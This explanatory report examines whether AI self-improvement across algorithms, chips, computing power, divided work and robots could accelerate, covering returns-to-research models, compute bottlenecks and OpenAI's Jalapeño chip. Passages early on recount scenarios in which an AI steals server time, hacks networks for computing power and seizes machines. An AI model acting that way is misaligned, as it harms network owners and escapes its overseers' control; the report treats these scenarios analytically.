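# Self-improvement of AI along several dimensions at once: algorithms, chips, computing power, divided work and robots

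## What is the claim, and what must a reader know to judge it?

Self-improvement of AI is the use of AI systems to make better AI systems. Part of it is already happening. According to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems at the AI company Anthropic did 1% of the research and development work on their own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August. This work is mostly software, but AI progress also depends on hardware and on the people and machines that produce it. The larger claim is therefore that AI could come to improve five things at once: algorithms, chips, computing power, the division of work, and robots.

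Better algorithms would let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, so the same machines could train a stronger system or run more copies of it. Chips specialised for the arithmetic that AI models use would do more of it per second and per unit of electricity. More computing power, whether an AI bought it, rented it or got it by hacking, would allow bigger training runs and more experiments. If many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) divided the research among them, they could work on separate problems at the same time. Robots could build and run chip factories (fabs) and build more robots, so human labour would limit the supply of hardware less.

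The strong form of the claim is that gains in any of these five dimensions lead to further gains in the others, so overall progress accelerates. Better algorithms help to design better chips, better chips run more agents, the agents find better algorithms, and the next gain of the same size arrives sooner. The weak form is that the gains multiply only once. AI ends up far more capable than an advance in any single dimension would have made it, and progress then continues at whatever pace human effort and money allow. Much of the apparent evidence for the strong form supports only the weak one.

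### Where the idea comes from

Writers usually trace the argument to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that made the essay famous, which Yudkowsky (2013) reprints in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Good defines this machine as one that surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he argues, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

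The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because a machine that can design a better one might make only a slight improvement, or take a long time to do it. Good also considers only one dimension, the design of machines, and doesn't say whether that means programs or circuits.

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned Good's conclusion into a question about returns on investment. An AI can invest its cognitive work in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which yields more cognitive work to invest, and he asked how large these returns are. He illustrated the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron leads to. While k was below 1, each further pull on the control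 rod raised the neutron count, which then levelled off. At a k of 1.0006, the count kept doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

The levelling-off illustrates the weak form fairly well. The doubling falls somewhat short of the strong form, because the reaction in a reactor with a constant k doubles at regular intervals, while acceleration requires each doubling to take less time than the last. Fermi had also calculated the threshold in advance, whereas Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to do the same for AI.

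In his fastest scenario, the AI first rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing servers, because neither requires a new chip factory. Only later does it build faster processors, using technology it has invented in the meantime. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* has a blunter version, in which a superintelligent machine hacks into vulnerable networks for their computing power, takes over mobile machines and uses them to build more machines. This version outlines all five dimensions, or nearly all. But the FAQ starts from a machine that is already superintelligent and doesn't estimate how long any step would take, so it describes what such a machine might do and gives little reason to think that the loop would start.

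Others have since sorted self-improvement into levels, including hardware, learning, code, the number of copies and outside resources. On this view, returns diminish quickly within each level, but gains on separate levels multiply. If each of thirty levels gave one doubling, the total gain would be a factor of about a billion, even without a feedback loop. This is the most ambitious version of the weak form. The figure depends entirely on the levels being independent, and nobody has measured whether they are.

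The language of the strong form now appears in company strategy. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes OpenAI's data centres, chips, models and products as one system, "with each layer strengthening the next". Better software gets more out of the hardware, hardware designed for the company's own models runs them more cheaply, better products bring in revenue, and the revenue pays for more research and infrastructure. Friar calls this a compounding advantage. The post supports the claim that the layers raise one another's value, and it comes with measurements of a new chip. But the strong form would need evidence that each generation of improvements arrives sooner than the last, and the post has no figures on this.

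### Multiplying once, and compounding

If software improves so that it needs half the computation for the same result, and chips become twice as fast, effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) quadruples. If the number of chips also doubles, effective compute grows eightfold. These are large one-time gains, and the fact that they multiply does not cause another doubling.

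Because gains in the different dimensions multiply, progress in one makes progress in the others more valuable. Yudkowsky's example is an innovation that costs a million dollars and makes every process in a company 1% better. It would be a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million dollars and an excellent one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, a better algorithm is more valuable to someone with more chips to run it on. Yudkowsky added that in everyday life we expect such feedback loops to die down. He gave human evolution as an exception, since brains grew about fourfold while their "algorithms" improved, but he could extract hardly any numbers from it.

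Growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells the simplest example, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, a pattern known as Moore's law. If AI took over the research that keeps this going, each doubling of computing speed would also double the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling would take half as long. The table compares this case with ordinary exponential growth.

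| Doublings so far | Computing speed | Year reached if every doubling takes two years | Year reached if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 times | 8 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | 10 | 3.875 |

In the right-hand column, infinitely many doublings occur before year four. Ord does not take the infinity literally, and doubts that anyone in the field does. Something stops the process first, and a likely limit is the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Doublings can speed up for a while even with a fixed generation time, provided that each trip brings a bigger gain (twofold, then fourfold, then sixteenfold). But Ord proves that growth with a fixed generation time never reaches infinity at a finite date, however big the gains become. Reaching infinity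 at a finite date requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero.

The five dimensions differ greatly in how soon an improvement can be used for further research. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Even in software, a large training run can take three months or more.

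### Feedback loops and diminishing returns

A feedback loop exists when a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this is arguably true of most technologies. Better computers have long helped engineers design better computers, but this has not led to explosive progress. So showing that a loop exists settles very little, and the argument is about how strong the loop is.

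Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the simplest model. Once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let the same stock of chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms, and so on. Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and each further improvement takes more effort than the one before. Chan and colleagues note that this has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a constant rate of progress has required more and more research labour.

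Economists summarize the balance in one number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and we ignore effort wasted on duplicate work, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers.

- If r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers do it in the same time, and growth stays exponential.
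- If r is 2, the next doubling needs only about 1.4 times as much research, so the doubled workforce finishes in about 70% of the time. Growth accelerates.
- If r is one half, the next doubling needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. The loop keeps turning, more slowly each time.

Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. It therefore leaves out diminishing returns, which is why its growth accelerates so quickly.

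Researchers usually estimate r from history. Epoch AI explains that the conventional model puts r above 1 if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that went into it. This inference tacitly assumes that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would get the same returns as human researchers did while their supply of chips grew every year.

The value of r for a single loop is also not enough to tell whether growth will become explosive, which is the best reason to consider several dimensions together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that what matters is the sum of all the loops, those that run through the economy as well as those that run through technology. Growth explodes if together they outweigh the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Loops that would each die out alone might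 therefore sustain each other.

### Complements and substitutes

Whether they would depends on how far one input can replace another. Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, as when an AI system writes code that a programmer would otherwise write. They are complements when more of one is of little use without the other.

Yudkowsky illustrates complements with meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. A bun always takes one unit of effort to make, but each hot dog takes more than the last: one unit for the first, two for the second, three for the third. Nine meals therefore take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns, or 54 in all. If a magical factory then supplies the buns without any effort, the nine units saved are not enough for a tenth meal, because the tenth hot dog takes ten. Hot dogs are now the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits the number of meals,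 and further progress in making buns will not help.

Something similar can happen inside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. The system's total computation is the sum of what the two processes use. Suppose each uses half. If AI cuts the computation for its half by a factor of ten, the total falls from 100 to 55. If AI cuts it by a factor of a thousand, the total is still just over 50. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates, perhaps dramatically, and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other half as well. During the spurt, an observer could easily mistake it for what the strong form of the claim describes.

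How the five dimensions combine is thus partly an empirical question. Chips and algorithms multiply in the definition of effective compute, but progress in one can't necessarily make up for a lack of the other, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If the necessary experiments grow along with the largest models, a million extra AI researchers without extra chips could spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed.

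### Automation, acceleration, explosion

People often conflate three events when they discuss self-improvement. Full automation means that AI does every task in AI research. Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising although no outside input, such as human labour, increases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same standard, which excludes both a temporary rise in the growth rate and a rise that settles at a new constant rate. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues use the phrase, is an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. That is better called explosive growth, because it is a property of equations that nobody will ever observe.

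Good argues that full automation would lead directly to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent one even after full automation. If r is below 1, full automation would bring a burst of progress that then fades. They also distinguish what AI could do from what it does, since slow adoption or regulation might keep humans in research jobs that AI could fill at the same cost.

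Growth can accelerate without becoming an explosion. If AI capability first took a year to double, and each later doubling took 1% less time than the one before, the growth rate would keep rising, but after fifty years a doubling would still take six months.

Even the weak form of the claim would be a reason for concern, though this case gets less attention. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level in research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. A one-time jump of that size might compress years of progress into months, even if r were below 1 and the burst later died away.

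Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of their own speed-up, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Self-reported speed-ups are weak evidence, and the gap between 9% and 15% is not wide. The calculation also covers only the loop through algorithms, leaving out the revenue that better AI earns, the chips that this revenue buys, and anything that robots might one day build.

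## Can better algorithms keep AI progress accelerating without more chips?

Software is the natural place to start because developers can use a better algorithm almost at once, without building a factory. The strong claim about software is that better algorithms alone would keep AI progress accelerating, even if nobody added another chip.

### The loop, step by step

In the software loop, more efficient algorithms yield more capable AI systems, or more copies of them, from the same chips. These systems write code, run experiments and interpret the results, and some of that work makes the algorithms more efficient still. Cunningham and colleagues describe each step by the percentage gain that results from a 1% gain in the step before. They multiply these figures to get the strength of the loop, so the loop is weak if either step has almost no effect. For example, if a 1% rise in algorithmic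 efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%, then a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.4% through the loop. Existing algorithms also affect discovery directly, by making the next improvement easier or harder to find. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up discovery by more than 1% through the loop and this direct effect combined. In other industries, diminishing returns have kept the direct effect well below 1%, so research by AI systems would have to supply the rest.

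Algorithmic efficiency has risen fast even with humans doing nearly all the research. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also collect higher estimates. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate threefold a year for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. For all stages of development together, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold a year and Ho (2026) tenfold. At threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability halves every seven and a half months, and at tenfold every three and a half. The recent pace is hard to estimate because little information exists on how much computation has gone into models since 2024.

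### What AI contributes now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures, which come from inside the company. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before the coding tool Claude Code launched in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

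Lines of code measure quantity, so an eightfold increase does not mean that research became eight times as fast. Anthropic concedes that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have taken on. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to make them. Presumably no manager would have assigned an engineer to that work for four years, so the job shouldn't count as four years saved.

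A March 2026 poll of 130 research staff avoids this problem because it covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and Becker and colleagues (2025) found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers less productive.

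Anthropic also repeats one test with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison with earlier models and with the human is more informative, because it shows that Claude went from roughly human level to far beyond it in under a year on a task with a fixed goal and a quick, reliable score.

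Real training code leaves much less room for improvement than the 52-fold figure suggests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that discovers algorithms. Its discoveries cut the training time of large language models by 1%. AlphaEvolve dates from 2025, and newer systems may well do better.

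Optimising code is also only part of research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

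Deciding what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, and asked various Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. The best model's idea was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was strong, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20% of the time. Claude seems fairly good at noticing when a researcher has gone off course, but much less good at improving on a strong decision. This is consistent with Epoch AI's tests in November 2026, in which recent models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts at research tasks.

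People therefore still direct most of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the humans'. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was only a minimal part of the agents' output. At Anthropic, AI did 26% of research and development in August with only broad supervision, which is the fourth level on a scale from zero to five. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and that Claude had not reached the fifth level, full autonomy, in any area.

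### From busier researchers to faster progress

AI progress speeds up by less than the researchers do, because experiments, training runs and human review also take time. How much less was disputed in spring 2026. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would require a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at around fivefold, provided that the gain is equivalent to every researcher working five times as fast.

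METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published better evidence in November after studying Anthropic's research for eleven weeks, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports the main figures in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

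Self-reported figures like the 12-fold one tend to be inflated. If this one is, a much smaller true gain accompanied the near-doubling of the pace, which would fit Redwood's guess much better than Anthropic's.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of it. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to tell by how much. He defends the redactions by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too.

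The pace of AI progress can also nearly double without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier near-doubling to April 2024. It roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with a stronger focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own attempts succeed. AI can hardly have caused this speedup, since the Claude model of March 2024 could manage only software tasks that take a person about four minutes.

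The acceleration since October 2025 is different if METR is right about its cause, but even then it fits both forms of the claim. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, so nobody knows whether the pace of progress would have risen without that growth. The evidence so far also fits a one-time doubling of the pace followed by steady progress.

### Do discoveries get harder faster than the workforce grows?

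Whether the pace would go on rising depends on how the growth of the AI workforce compares with diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues write this as an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at the same time. With λ at 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is above zero, a constant number of researchers makes ever smaller percentage gains.

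Under full automation with a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Since the returns to research, r, equal λ/β, the growth rate rises only if r is above 1.

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages over three subfields of AI research. Because the difference is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then a year's worth of progress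 at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The example is sensitive to its inputs. With a first doubling of seven and a half months, which corresponds to the threefold yearly gain of Ho and colleagues, the same nine doublings take about 29 months. The value of λ is also surprisingly high. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, but in practice some of them would duplicate each other's work, which is why Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1. If we set λ to 1 and keep r the same, the exponent shrinks from 0.39 to 0.28, and tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months with the original first doubling. With both changes it takes a little over three years, which would still be an enormous acceleration.

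The example is cautious in one respect, because its first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is today's pace with mostly human researchers. If full automation suddenly added millions of researchers, the first doubling would presumably be much shorter.

All of this requires r to be above 1. The averages in the example come from Ho and Whitfill (2025). Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) collects more estimates, including one by Davidson and Houlden (2025), one by Eth and Davidson (2025) and several by Epoch AI.

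| Estimate | What it covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Three subfields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 (across three 90% intervals) |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, counting new capabilities as well as efficiency | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, allowing for limited experiments | none given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Epoch AI | Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 | none given |
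| Epoch AI | Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | none given |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.8 | none given |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals excludes values below 1. Whitfill and Wu summarize an earlier survey by Erdil and colleagues (2024) as finding that r could be above 1, although the evidence is imperfect and differs between fields. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone would drive accelerating progress at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, which seems reasonable given these estimates.

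The estimates could be too high or too low. The main reason to think they are too high is that the data come from years when computing power grew rapidly. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computation and relatively small ones when they train with little. Statisticians would credit such a gain to software, though it would have been far smaller without the new chips. The estimates may be too low because most leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, including better ways for a model to use tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although even a great many mediocre researchers may be unable to do the work of one genius.

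The measure of research labour is also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses contributors from neighbouring subfields. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would mean growth of at least ten percent and possibly far more.

### Would research run short of computing power?

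The equation leaves out chips. The compute objection is that software improvements depend on growing computing power, and that this dependence has been hard to see because computing power has grown throughout the field's history.

A shortage of chips could hold back progress even if AI made all the necessary discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how limited computation could hold back the gains from better algorithms. Economists normally multiply the quality of algorithms, A, by training computation, T, to get capability. In the extreme model, better algorithms help only as long as A is no larger than T. Suppose that T is 100. When A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000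 to 10,000. When A rises further to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until someone adds more chips.

But developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the chips they had. The historical record fits both explanations, but they lead to opposite forecasts for a world where AI does the research with a fixed number of chips.

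Chips might also matter because researchers need them to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace computation, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and the years included differ by company.

Their method relies on the fact that computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A company that can easily replace labour with computation should respond by buying far more computation per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which computation per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation. Labour and computation are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

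Whitfill and Wu estimated σ under two different assumptions about what research needs. Their baseline version assumes that researchers need computation, regardless of how large the leading models are. It gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computation strong substitutes. The alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, so the computation for each experiment grows as the models do. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without more experiments.

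The same data support opposite answers because the price of an experiment depends on its size. A unit of computation became much cheaper, and companies shifted spending from wages to computation, as one would expect if computation can substitute for labor. But the price of an experiment close to the size of the largest models rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

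If σ is above 1, whether growth in the software loop becomes explosive still depends on whether λ is larger than β, as in the previous section. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments limits research, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then become explosive only if β were negative, meaning that discoveries got easier as the field advanced. In that case a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

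More efficient algorithms would not remove the ceiling. They reduce the computing power an experiment needs, but they improve the largest models by the same factor, so the number of full-size experiments a company can run stays the same. Learning more from small experiments could help. If researchers can predict the behaviour of a full-size model from a test a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many useful tests. But a fixed advantage raises the ceiling only once, so AI systems would have to keep getting better at such predictions for the loop to keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could plausibly improve this.

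The weakest part of the study is its data on research computation. Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research computation for every three on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to all four companies in every year. As a result, the number of full-size experiments per year, one of the inputs whose effect they want to measure, never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot. A later estimate by You (2025) puts 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 into experiments and only 10% into the final training of released models. The two sources may define research differently, but they differ too much to allow much confidence in either value of σ.

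Agents that write code and experiments that test it compete for the same chips. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It evidently thought that more AI labour was worth giving up some experiments. This counts against the idea that a lack of experiments was already the only thing holding research back, though the share may have started out tiny. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

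A direct experiment would be more informative than any of these data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give their teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Companies could make the experiment cheaper by using AI agents in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

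Data could also run short. Millidge (2025) argues that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering seems to be a one-time gain, but AI systems could help build new training tasks, especially ones whose answers a computer can check. AI research has many such tasks, so AI might improve quickly at the skills used in that research while its other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, in which models would become much better at optimising algorithms but the effect on the wider economy would be smaller and very uneven.

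### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues derive their 15% threshold from three quantities: the returns to research, how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capability. Acceleration is self-sustaining if their product is above 1.

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the effect of efficiency on capability from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to raise research productivity by a factor of at least 2.7, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic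 would reach the threshold if adopting the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Their 9% estimate of the actual gain is simpler. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. If we take the staff's fourfold estimate at face value, productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, or grew about 9% per point. This is probably too high for the whole period, since the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate and covers only engineers' own tasks, which are just part of research. The gain from the latest points could be higher than 9%, because each new generation of models seems to help researchers more than the one before.

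The 12-fold figure in the staff reports that METR collected in the autumn is about double what employees had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. At 15% per point, productivity doubles every five points. So if the newer internal model scored less than five points above Mythos 5, the employees' reports would put Anthropic past the threshold. The same objections to self-reports apply, and the gain for the research process as a whole would again be smaller.

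The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research inputs have grown only threefold, the returns to research are about 2. The threshold then falls to around 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would already be enough. If research inputs have grown faster than threefold, which is likely now that companies run so many coding agents, the threshold rises again.

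A different calculation by Cunningham and colleagues makes the loop look much weaker. It depends on how much a more capable agent helps compared with running more agents, and on the share of the research budget spent running them. Their figures for the former, which rest on research from 2023, imply that a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI agents for an extra point to raise research effort by 15%. If it spent a tenth, an extra point would add at most 3%. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what AI companies spend on running agents.

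## What does AI gain by designing its own chips?

Better chips add computing power, which could relieve the shortage of experiments that might stall AI's improvement of its own software. AI systems now do a good part of the chip design work. But people still decide what a specialised AI chip is for, and most of its advantage comes from that decision.

### Why a specialised chip beats a general one

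A language model repeats a few operations over and over. All About Circuits lists large matrix multiplications, attention (which relates each piece of a text to the others) and generating the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. Most AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which can also run many other kinds of program. In an interview with All About Circuits, an engineer named Rastegari says that supporting more kinds of work takes extra silicon, which makes the chip less efficient. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) leaves out this extra silicon.

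A larger saving comes from moving less data. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and stores each weight in 16 bits, the chip must read 200 gigabytes per token. Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom, can read 15.4 terabytes a second from its memory, so one chip could give a single user at most 77 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic was. With 4-bit weights, the limit rises to about 308. Lower precision also makes the arithmetic circuits smaller, but it may make the answers less accurate.

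Jalapeño's matrix unit is a weight-stationary systolic array, a grid of small multipliers in which the weights stay put while other data flow past. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* places it in the same family as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Each group of cores has its own nearby slice of memory, as Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) explain in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, so data seldom have to cross the whole chip.

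According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, and completes a request 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. Inference means running a finished model rather than training it. Shan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis watched the tests in OpenAI's lab, but the numbers came from OpenAI and did not cover the long sessions typical of AI agents.

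They also think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are the fairer comparison, because they use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt than the best public Rubin results, but about the same number per dollar. It has room to improve, because it ran without speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them at once. OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres rather than money, so the gain per watt matters more to it than the gain per dollar.

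In return, OpenAI gave up some flexibility. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the chip isn't designed for training, and OpenAI will keep using Nvidia's chips for that. Jalapeño is still useful for self-improvement because research agents run on inference, and so does much of reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce a huge number of attempts. Moving that work to Jalapeño would free GPUs for pretraining.

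### From architecture to working silicon

Chip development starts with the architecture, which sets out what the chip should compute, how much memory it needs and how its parts connect. Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data move through the circuits on each tick of the clock. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* explains that synthesis software converts this code into logic gates, and layout software positions the circuits and routes the wires between them. Designers also verify that the chip does what it should and that signals arrive on time. They repeat each stage several times before the tape-out, when the finished design goes to the fab to be made into the first samples. Engineers test these samples and write software for them, and if they find a serious fault, they send a corrected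 design back to the fab.

Different experts usually handle each stage of chip design. Fermilab (2026), an American physics laboratory that needs custom chips for its experiments, describes a proposed AI system that would give designers at each stage feedback for the next stage. The laboratory hopes to cut the time between specification and fabrication from months to weeks.

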